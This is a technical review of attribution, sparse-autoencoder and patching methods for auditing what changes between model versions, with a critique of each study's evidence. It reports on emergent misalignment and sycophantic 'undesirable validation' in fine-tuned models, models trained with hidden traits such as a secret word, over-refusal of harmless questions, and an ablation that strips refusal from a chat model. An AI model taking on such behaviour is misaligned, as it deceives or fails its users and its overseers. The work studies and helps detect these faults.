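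| Version of BERT | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.17 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| Group balance | 3.79 | 0.42 | 2.01 |
| Group-class balance | 4.43 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | 3.43 | 0.52 | 1.51 |
| Attention entropy | 2.95 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Causal debias | 3.83 | 0.48 | 2.10 |

Four of the six debiasing methods made the model less fair on race, and only counterfactual augmentation made it much fairer. The methods' ranking may also depend on the training run, since figures from a later experiment in the same paper imply 4.50 for group balance and 3.05 for group-class balance, the reverse of their order here. An auditor therefore can't tell what a debiasing method changed from its name, but can check attributions against the measured change in unfairness.

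### Finding biased predictions and ranking models

Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. For methods that score each coordinate of a word's embedding, they combined the scores using either the mean, which keeps the sign, or the L2 norm, which measures only overall size. A comment's reliance score was the attribution score of its identity word or, if it had several, of the one with the largest absolute score.

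They first tested whether, within a single model, comments with higher reliance scores also had higher unfairness. The table shows some of the correlations for race. They prompted Qwen3-4B, a chat model, to label the comments and did not train it.

| Attribution variant | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
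| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and the L2 variants were useful for finding biased predictions, though much less so in the chat model. Wang and colleagues found that the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the largest L2 gradient scores had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. The model's confidence may explain part of this gap. When a model is almost certain of its label, no single word changes the probability much, so both the gradient and the unfairness tend to be small.

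The L2 norm discards the sign of a score, which shows whether a word favours or opposes a label. An auditor who needs that information would have to use the mean variants, which did poorly except for Occlusion, which did about as well with signs as without them. Deletion tests did not help in choosing a method. In BERT, deleting the words that DecompX scored highest reduced the model's confidence more than deleting the words any other method scored highest, but DecompX's correlation with unfairness was only 0.40.

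Feature attribution was less successful at comparing models. For each version, Wang and colleagues averaged the absolute reliance scores over 500 validation comments, or 200 for religion. They then compared the ranking of versions by this average with their ranking by unfairness on the test comments. Some methods did well in some cases, such as the L2 gradient for race and religion in BERT, but none consistently matched simply measuring unfairness on the validation comments, which was also the best way to identify the fairest version. Measuring unfairness also takes less computation, since it needs one extra run for each alternative group, whereas occlusion on Qwen3-4B took about four seconds per comment.

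The rankings are a coarse test because, with only seven versions, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The chat models provide no evidence about training, because their four "versions" were the same weights with different prompts, such as one telling the model not to rely on stereotypes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that attributions work within a model but not across models because debiasing alters the attributions. They did not test this conjecture, and there is another plausible explanation. Suppose a model gives a comment a 30% chance of being toxic without its identity word and 80% with either "black" or "white". The unfairness is zero because swapping the words doesn't change the prediction, but occlusion gives the identity word a score of 50 points. Counterfactual augmentation could produce this pattern, since it teaches a model to treat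 the groups alike without teaching it to ignore them. The attribution would then correctly measure the word's effect on the prediction, but not the unfairness. Replacing the word with the other group's word, instead of removing it, would fix this, but with two groups the absolute occlusion score would then be the unfairness measure itself.

The study shows that the versions behaved differently, but it gives an auditor little reason to treat a lower average attribution as evidence that a model has become fairer.

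### Models trained to ignore identity words

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of BERT with a penalty on the attribution of identity words. Dimanov and colleagues showed that such a penalty can lower attribution scores without removing the bias, but these models did become fairer on several measures. A penalty on gradient × input reduced average unfairness for race to about 1.5 points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

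Some bias remained, and the researchers checked whether attributions could still reveal it in the models debiased for race. Occlusion and most of the L2 variants worked about as well as before or better. Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the penalty targeted attention. Integrated Gradients also got worse when the penalty targeted a gradient method.

These results are compatible with Dimanov and colleagues' warning, because a correlation within one model does not depend on the overall size of the scores. If a penalty cut every identity word's score to a tenth, the most biased predictions would still have the highest scores, so an auditor could still find them. But an auditor who compared the scores with the original model's would see a 90% fall in reliance, whether unfairness had dropped by 90% or not at all.

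### Harmful medical advice in a small chat model

In *Position*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) propose a general framework for explaining changes between versions of a model. They list ten properties such an explanation should have and judge which families of methods naturally provide them. They credit feature attribution with three: it compares models on the same inputs, it can highlight differences that accompany the change in behaviour, and people can understand it. They don't credit it with robustness to changes such as rephrased prompts, specificity to the intervention, or causally testable claims. These are judgements, not experimental results, and an auditor can supply some of the missing properties with repeated training runs and placebo models.

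To illustrate the framework, they ran a smaller version of the medical-advice experiment on the same Qwen2.5 model, with 15 prompts instead of 93. They used Integrated Gradients with a zero embedding as the baseline, although such models never learn to treat a zero embedding as a missing word. They show the attribution differences for one prompt, where words including "mild" and "headache" received more attribution, and link this shift to the harmful advice.

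That link is doubtful because they explained the log-likelihood of the original model's answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole answer. If that answer was the safer one, a positive Δφ for "mild" means that the word now does more to support the safer answer, and doesn't show that it promotes the harmful one. To study the choice between the two answers, an auditor could subtract the log-likelihood of one from that of the other.

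The scores can also rise when support for the answer falls. Consider these invented log-likelihoods for the original model's answer:

| Input | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | −40 | −60 |
| Zero-embedding baseline | −100 | −150 |
| Sum of attribution scores | 60 | 90 |

Fine-tuning made the answer less likely, but the sum of the attribution scores rose by 30 because the answer's log-likelihood fell even more at the baseline. This alone could make several words appear to gain influence.

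The researchers then compared the two models' internal activity, which was similar in the early layers and differed most in the third-to-last of the 24 layers. Patching the original model's activity at that layer into the fine-tuned model made its answers more similar in meaning to the original model's.

This evidence is causal but locates the change only loosely. If the replacement covers every token, the patched model behaves like the original for the first 22 layers and like the fine-tuned model for the last two. Its answers should resemble the original's no matter where in the first 22 layers training changed the model. Patching an early layer too, as in the larger experiment, helps narrow the location. Similarity in meaning is also a less direct measure than how often the model recommends urgent care. Like the larger experiment, this one doesn't test the claim about "mild".

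### Safety training that teaches consequences

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, studied the problem behind the Python question. They argue that models respond to alarming language instead of the consequences of answering. Their benchmark has 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background sounds either dangerous or innocent, and answering is either harmful or harmless, which gives four combinations.

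Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 4,000 answers that reason about consequences. Two comparison copies were trained on answers to prompts from the same pool. One dataset contained more general safety reasoning, and the other contained the same answers with the reasoning removed.

The study measured attribution with gradient × input on the logits of the first six tokens each model generated, then summed the scores for each sentence. It reports that the question received much higher positive scores than the background only in the model trained on consequences. In the original model and the other two copies, the scores were more balanced or even negative.

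The other two copies are a partial control. Neither showed the same pattern, so safety training on these prompts is not enough to produce it. But the comparison includes only one model of each kind, and the datasets differ in more than their subject. One Qwen3 model wrote the reasoning about consequences and a smaller one wrote the general safety reasoning, so style could explain some of the difference. The attribution analysis includes neither the number of requests behind the heatmaps nor a significance test.

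The outputs also differ between models. An ordinary chat model may open with "Sorry", while a model trained on reasoning may open by restating the request. The restatement would depend on the request's words, whether or not the model later bases its decision on them. Scoring the same refusal and the same helpful opening in every model would avoid this problem.

The models' behaviour is a further reason for caution:

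| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers harmful questions with innocent backgrounds | Refuses harmless questions with alarming backgrounds | Answers XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.6% | 26.0% | 65.6% |
| Trained without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| Trained on safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Trained on consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 70.6% |

The model refused about twice as many harmless questions with alarming backgrounds, when it should have refused fewer if it had come to rely on the question instead of the background. It also behaved much like the copy trained on general safety reasoning, although the researchers found the attribution shift in only one of the two. It improved slightly on XSTest, which has no separate background sentences.

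A real shift towards the question could still have occurred alongside a general increase in refusals, but the auditor would need the change in offset to know whether it did. The experiment gives strong evidence that behaviour changed, some evidence that the attributions changed, and little evidence that the change in attribution explains the behaviour. Wu, Quan and colleagues describe their interpretability analyses as limited to surface-level correlations.

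### A check on the methods themselves

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input may not be accurate enough for these comparisons. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested them on conversations in which Llama-3-8B or a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave an unsafe reply. The researchers identified the important text in each conversation by deleting text and having the model reply again. They then measured how often an attribution method ranked a randomly chosen character from the important text above one from elsewhere, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

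Integrated Gradients with a zero-embedding baseline scored 53.3% and gradient × input scored 51.7%, while the paper's own detector scored 94.4%. The researchers point out that gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from the effect of deleting text when several words share the effect or when the output has levelled off.

Subtracting one model's scores from the other's can't add information that neither set contains. The test used long conversations, and the methods may do better on short questions like the Python one. Even so, an auditor should run a similar deletion test on both models before interpreting a difference in their scores.

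### Three ways of fine-tuning the same model

*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, which compares building-regulation models, handles the choice of output better. It removed one word at a time from a regulation and measured the change in the log-probability of a fixed piece of computer code. It used the same code for all three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so differences in what the models would have written did not affect the scores.

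The LoRA and QLoRA models' scores were more similar to each other than to the fully fine-tuned model's, a significant difference across 79 regulations (p < 0.001). But there was only one model for each training method, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning in general.

The low average cosine similarity between full fine-tuning and LoRA, about 0.29, would not be unusual if two fully fine-tuned models with different seeds were about as dissimilar. The comparison also leaves out the model before fine-tuning, so there is no Δφ to show which words gained or lost influence through training.

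The researchers suggest that the more even scores of the LoRA and QLoRA models may reflect uncertainty or weaker learning. Consistent with this, the fully fine-tuned model tended to produce code closer to the reference, but the researchers did not test whether more concentrated scores led to better code. They also stress that the scores don't measure correctness.

### Instruction tuning

An older comparison concerns instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared Meta's LLaMA with Vicuna, a chat model that other developers trained from it. They used a form of gradient × input to score how much each prompt word contributed to each token of the response. They rescaled the scores for each response token so that the top prompt word got 10, and set low scores to zero.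 They then combined the scores $S_{n,m}$ of prompt word $n$ into a density:

$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\big(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\big)^{1/4}}$$

Words that influence many parts of the response have a higher density. A word that scores 10 for a single response token has a density of 1. If it scores 10 for each of 16 tokens, the density is 160/20 = 8. The researchers normalised the results to make different prompts comparable, and averaged them over the words that state the instruction. They labelled each response by whether it followed the instruction.

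| Prompt set | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words had a higher average density for Vicuna than for LLaMA on all three prompt sets. Wu, Yao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model recognise instructions and keep using them as it writes.

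However, each model's scores come from its own responses. On Self-Instruct and LIMA, LLaMA's average score is close to Vicuna's average for responses that did not follow the instruction. LLaMA may therefore score lower largely because it follows instructions less often, and not because it would use the instruction words differently when writing the same response. Scoring a fixed set of responses with both models would separate these possibilities. The comparison supports a claim about the responses the models usually give, but it is weaker evidence that training changed how much particular words influence a given output.

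Instruction tuning may also have strengthened a sensitivity to instructions that the base model already had. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how models' attention changed when researchers added an instruction to a sentence. LLaMA's attention changed noticeably even without instruction tuning. The change was stronger in the deeper layers of Vicuna and Alpaca, both trained from LLaMA. This is only indirect evidence, because attention isn't the same as influence on the output.

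### Newer comparisons

*SafeMath* (2026) is closer to a safety audit. It compares a maths model before and after a safety intervention, using maths word problems with harmful content. The intervention sometimes improved the model's answers as well as its safety. On problems where a wrong answer became right, Integrated Gradients scores fell sharply for the harmful words and the five tokens on either side. The researchers suggest the model got these problems right because it focused less on the harmful words.

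The result covers only problems where the answer improved, so the lower scores may be a general effect of the intervention rather than the cause of the improvement. If the scores fell just as much on problems that stayed wrong, the fall would not explain the better answers. The window around each harmful word can also include numbers or other parts of the problem, so the lower average may not come from the harmful word. A better test would be to replace the harmful words in the problems with neutral ones and run the original model again. If the harmful words were causing the errors, the model should then get more of the same problems right.

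An audit can also miss part of a change if it measures attribution for only some tokens. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) studies why summaries lose emotional tone after preference training. It applies Integrated Gradients only to the tenth of tokens with the strongest sentiment. This suits a question about emotional words, but it can't show whether training also changed the influence of the other tokens.

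*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) includes a stronger check on individual scores. The researchers use attribution to explain why a model chose a wrong token over an alternative, and they follow the attributions across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to move the model away from its error. This supports the claim that those tokens influenced the error in the model tested. The researchers would need to repeat the masking experiment at both checkpoints being compared, on the tokens whose scores changed most, to show that a change in the tokens' influence explains how the error developed.

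## Attribution to features inside the model

Word scores are hard to combine across prompts. "Kill" appears in the Python question but not in a request for a cocaine recipe, so an auditor can't average its attribution over both. A feature inside the model that responds to requests for forbidden help could be active on both. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give this as an advantage of scoring internal features. The same features recur across tokens and prompts, so averaging their scores reduces the noise from any particular wording.

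These features are usually the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activity at one layer from a small selection of learned directions:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $a$ is the list of numbers that represents one token at that layer, $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $z_j$ is how active the latent is, and $b$ is a constant. For any one token, almost all the $z_j$ are zero. An SAE usually has many more latents than $a$ has numbers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. Researchers work out what a latent stands for mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

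### The first-order formula

The direct way to measure a latent's influence on a reply is to set the latent to its average activity, rerun the model and see how much less probable the reply becomes. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a reply $C$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If $a_t$ is the activity at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activity over a large set of prompts and $d_i$ has length 1, the replacement changes $a_t$ by

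$$v = -\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\, d_i$$

Rerunning the model for each of 2 million latents would cost too much. But for a small change $v$, the loss changes by about $g_t \cdot v$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. Substituting $v$ gives the attribution score:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss along the latent's direction, and the second is the latent's distance from its average activity. The score is gradient × input, with average activity as the baseline and the reply's log-probability as the output. If the slope is −0.2 and the latent is 3 units above average, the score is 0.6. Setting the latent to its average would then raise the loss by about 0.6, which would cut the reply's probability by about 45%.

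Dupre la Tour and Mossing then take a second reply to the same prompt, $C'$, that doesn't show the behaviour they are studying, and subtract its score. The model processes the prompt before it writes either reply, so the activity is the same for both and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The result is the attribution of $\log P(C) - \log P(C')$, a version of the logit difference for whole replies. The researchers average this attribution over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of replies, then rank the latents.

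The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and uses the activity along the latent's direction instead. With 2 million latents, some are bound to have similar directions, so one can score highly because another is active.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already applied first-order estimates to SAE latents, using zero as the baseline when there was only one prompt to explain. The choice of baseline matters for a latent that is always active at about the same level. Its activation is far from zero but close to its own average, so OpenAI's formula assigns it almost no attribution.

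### When the estimate fails

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays nearly constant between the latent's actual activity and its average. For example, if the output follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the latent is at 6 with an average of 0, replacing the latent with its average lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the formula predicts a fall of only 0.015. *AtP* (2024) found many such underestimates in attention, where a softmax produces the same kind of flat region, and reduced them by recomputing the softmax exactly.

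*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared first-order estimates with exact replacements, mainly for attention heads. The largest part of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^{\mathsf T}Hv$, where $v$ is the change in the component's activation and $H$ contains the output's second derivatives. This part comes mostly from the layers after the component, so examining the component alone doesn't reveal it. The table gives the average error for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The correction computes slope and curvature at five points between the original and replacement activations.

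| Model and task | First-order estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 48.7% |

Averaging over more prompts may not reduce the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a component's error tends to be consistent across prompts for the same task, and that a few components account for most of the total error. An auditor would therefore gain more from rerunning the model for the top few latents than from adding prompts.

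Estimates that pass through a second SAE have a further problem if that SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept in 74 to 89% of cases. A first-order estimate doesn't account for this change. OpenAI's formula avoids the problem because it estimates a latent's effect on the reply directly.

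Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions for 116 SAE latents in GPT-2 on film reviews. Scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The scores correlated at most 0.28 with the size of a latent's effect under steering, and they didn't significantly predict the effect's direction. When the researchers removed active latents one at a time, scores for individual sentences correlated weakly with the direction of the effect (0.09 to 0.14), but averaging the scores over sentences made the correlation negative (−0.31 to −0.44).

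That result raises doubts about the main attraction of internal features, but the test compared scores for one output with effects on another. The scores explained a separate classifier that read sentiment from the latents, while the effects were changes in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the latents most aligned with a similar classifier, which separated true from false statements, were not the ones that most affected the model's answers. OpenAI's formula explains the model's own replies, so it doesn't have this mismatch.

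### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried latent attribution on two models with known faults. The first was trained on inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of replies to prompts that this model sometimes answered acceptably and sometimes badly. The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a fault they call undesirable validation, and they collected 148 pairs for it. In each study they kept the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference.

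Many of the top latents in the first study were obviously connected with misbehaviour. The words most closely aligned with their directions included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". To check whether the latents affected behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each one, subtracting its direction from the faulty model's activity and adding it to the activity of a separate model without the fault. They then graded the new replies.

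The comparison list contained the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the faulty model and the separate one. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour, and the average effect was larger.

The same latent came first on both attribution lists. Steering with it also had the strongest effect on both faults, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words aligned with it included "screaming" and "unacceptable", it was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced incendiary replies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

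The steering results are good evidence that the lists contain latents that can change the behaviour, since the researchers graded newly generated replies and compared the effects with those of random latents. It is less clear that attribution is a better guide than activity, because the two lists also drew on different data. The attribution list came from replies sorted by the behaviour of interest, while the activity list came from two models that may differ in many other respects. Some of attribution's advantage may come from the sorting.

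### Two replies or two models

The attribution difference in these studies compares two replies from one model, so it is not Δφ. Using one model removes several sources of error, because the weights, embeddings, chat format and average activity are the same for both replies, and no second training run adds variation. The method also works when the developer hasn't released the base model.

But the result explains why the model gives one reply rather than another, and training may not have changed this. The provocative latent could have favoured the same replies just as strongly before fine-tuning.

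An auditor with both models could find out by scoring the same pair of replies in each. For one latent at one token, let $u$ be the slope of $\log P(C) - \log P(C')$ along the latent's direction and $s$ the distance from average activity, so that the score is $us$. With $B$ for the base model and $A$ for the aligned model,

$$u_A s_A - u_B s_B = u_B\,(s_A - s_B) + s_A\,(u_A - u_B)$$

The first term reflects a change in the latent's activity, and the second reflects a change in how strongly the reply depends on the latent. If $s$ is 2 in both models and $u$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 with no change in activity. This could happen if training altered only the layers after the SAE.

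This calculation reintroduces some of the difficulties of comparing models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing attribution on replies that the model produced, but the aligned model may produce a reply that the base model would almost never write. The auditor could collect pairs from each model and check whether the results agree.

The score $s$ also depends on which model's average the auditor uses. If training raises a latent's activation by the same amount on every prompt and the auditor recomputes the average for the aligned model, $s$ doesn't change. The auditor could therefore miss the kind of general shift that some LoRA fine-tuning produces. Using the base model's average for both models would include the shift in the score.

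### Changes in activity between models

OpenAI researchers had earlier used a simpler method that compares activity alone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and measured how much each latent's average activity rose on 44 prompts. From 2.1 million latents, they kept 1,000 with large increases, steered with each, and selected the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth by increase in activity. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

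Activity served only as a first filter here, as it does in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which also looks for causal latents among those whose activity shifted. This filter can exclude a causal latent, because one that gained influence without becoming more active would not have reached the steering stage.

It can also include latents that respond only to the subject of the training data, such as medicine. To cancel those changes, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compares each misaligned model with a placebo like the one Ciaperoni and colleagues used, a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. Across four models and three fields, 17 to 35% of the misaligned copies' replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% of the benign copies' replies.

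Even with this control, a latent's rank by change in activity did not correlate with its effect under steering. The researchers read descriptions of the highest-ranked latents and chose about 30 candidates per model, of which 20% induced misalignment. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The highest misalignment rate at settings that kept replies coherent averaged 0.06 to 0.2% for the random latents and 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Reading the descriptions therefore helped identify latents that induce misalignment better than the size of the change alone. The fine-tuning used a single random seed, so some changes in activity may not recur in another run.

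### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on the base model may have no latent for a concept that first appears during fine-tuning. A crosscoder is meant to cover such concepts by learning one set of latents from both the base and fine-tuned models. Each latent has one activation for a given text but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction is close to zero, the concept appears to be new in the fine-tuned model.

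Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these apparently new concepts are false positives. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the researchers' tests. The cause was a penalty in the crosscoder's training, which multiplies a latent's activity by the combined length of its two directions. This leads to two errors:

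- If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the concept is still there.
- If a concept is equally present in both models, the crosscoder may store it as two latents, one for each model. With an activity of 2 and directions of length 1, a shared latent costs 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate latents cost 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one.

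Minder and colleagues detected these errors by finding the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best explained each model's activity, then dividing the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

A different crosscoder, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. This discourages storing a concept twice, because two separate latents use up two places and a shared one uses only one. Most of the latents it labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed the tests. Minder and colleagues then split the 3,176 most chat-specific latents into two halves, added each half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the opening tokens of a reply, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap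 with the chat model's predictions and the other half closed 6%.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers between conversation turns, so an auditor interested in safety training would need to separate those latents from the rest. A crosscoder also can't show whether training created a concept or made an existing one active on different text.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed the opposite problem, where a crosscoder misses a real change. Narrow fine-tuning may alter the activity so little that the crosscoder uses nearly all its latents for what the models share. They reserved some latents for the differences between the models and added a loss term for predicting those differences. They tested this on 10 models trained to have a particular trait, such as a false belief or a secret word, and found latents that could steer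 the trained behaviour in every setting. Because the traits were known, this is a stronger test than most comparisons of chat models. However, the method did no better than simpler ones that compare activity without an SAE.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents are active. SAEs trained on base models reconstructed the activity of chat models only 7 to 9% less well. In Gemma 2 2B, only five of the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the base model were also in the chat model's top 64. The researchers built a direction from each set of 64 and removed it from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's set reduced it only to about 70%.

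This is good evidence that latents from the base model's SAE can control refusal in the chat model. The small overlap between the lists is harder to interpret. The researchers measured the chat model's activity on its last chat marker and the base model's on a line break, so some of the difference may come from the format.

### Checks on the latents themselves

An SAE can produce readable latents even for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image classifiers to test heatmaps. A separate language model described each latent, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The scores were often close to those for trained models,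 especially with larger models.

A random network can still represent "kill" consistently, so an SAE can find a latent for the word even if the network has learned nothing about it. Latents in the random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained networks covered a wider range. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about a latent for a single word than about one that responds to many phrasings of the same idea.

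In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. The table compares their random baselines with fully trained SAEs.

| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
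| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The reconstruction and editing figures come from a baseline that was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their starting positions stayed at 0.8 or above. Within that limit, a direction could still learn to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma 2 2B. With the directions completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

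Their test on artificial data is more worrying for an audit. They generated activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while explaining 71% of the variation in activity. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE is likely to miss a feature that is active only on rare, dangerous requests, and latent attribution can't rank a feature that has no latent.

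These checks weaken the claim that a latent's description identifies something the model learned. The steering results still stand, because adding a direction can change a model's behaviour regardless of how researchers found it. An auditor can run a similar check on attribution by applying the formula to 2 million random directions, without running the model again. If the best of these score nearly as high as the best SAE latents, the high scores may come more from the number of directions tried than from anything the SAE learned.

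## Checking an attributed change by intervention

If "kill" has a lower attribution score after safety training, replacing the word should affect the aligned model's refusals less than the base model's. An auditor can test that prediction in three ways. Editing the prompt measures the word's effect on the reply. Moving parts of one model into the other locates the change in the network. Repeating the training without the suspected cause tests which data produced the change.

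### Editing the prompt

In a hypothetical test, the auditor writes 100 harmless questions containing "kill", makes a second version of each with "stop" in its place, and counts how often each model refuses each version.

| | Base model | Aligned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with "kill" | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Questions with "stop" | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Effect of the word | 30 points | 10 points | 20 points |

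The effect of "kill" fell by 20 points. Replacing "kill" with "stop" shrinks the gap between the models from 25 points to 5, so most of the improvement depends on having "kill" in the question.

This is close to occlusion with "stop" as the baseline. An auditor who used occlusion to find the change should therefore test it on new prompts and count real refusals, or the test will only repeat the original calculation.

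Refusal rates can mislead too. If training lowered every refusal score by the same amount, fewer questions would score near the threshold. The word "kill" could then cause fewer refusals even though it raised the score as much as before. Reporting the change in score alongside the change in rate guards against this. The test still doesn't show whether the model learned something about "kill" or about alarming words in general.

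Varying the edit can help show whether a model is reacting to the wording of a text or to the idea it expresses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) rewrites the text that triggers a refusal at three distances from the original. The closest version is a paraphrase that keeps the same people, events and actions, the next may drop one of them, and the last may drop any number. The model was probably reacting to the wording if a paraphrase is enough to stop the refusals, and to the idea if they stop only when the action itself is gone.

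Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, used attribution to choose what to train on. They masked each word of a harmful prompt, measured how much the likelihood of a refusal changed, and had GPT-4o write harmless prompts around the highest-scoring words. Adding these prompts to the safety training, along with other changes, reduced false refusals by over 58%. The figure doesn't isolate what the attributed words contributed, because the other changes included training the model to decide the same way without its chat template. The scores may also understate the effect of some words, because Liu and colleagues held the model's reasoning fixed while masking the prompt and so didn't measure any effect a word had through the reasoning.

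### Moving weights and activity

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) directly measured where refusal had changed. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matched model without that training. Each layer has attention weights, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights, which process each token separately.

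Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it was trained from. They chose 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B refused and the DeepSeek model answered, and used a similar filter to find 100 harmless prompts for measuring false refusals.

| Weights copied into the base model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
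| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights carried most of the refusal that could be transferred, along with the false refusals. This may be partly because the model has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights.

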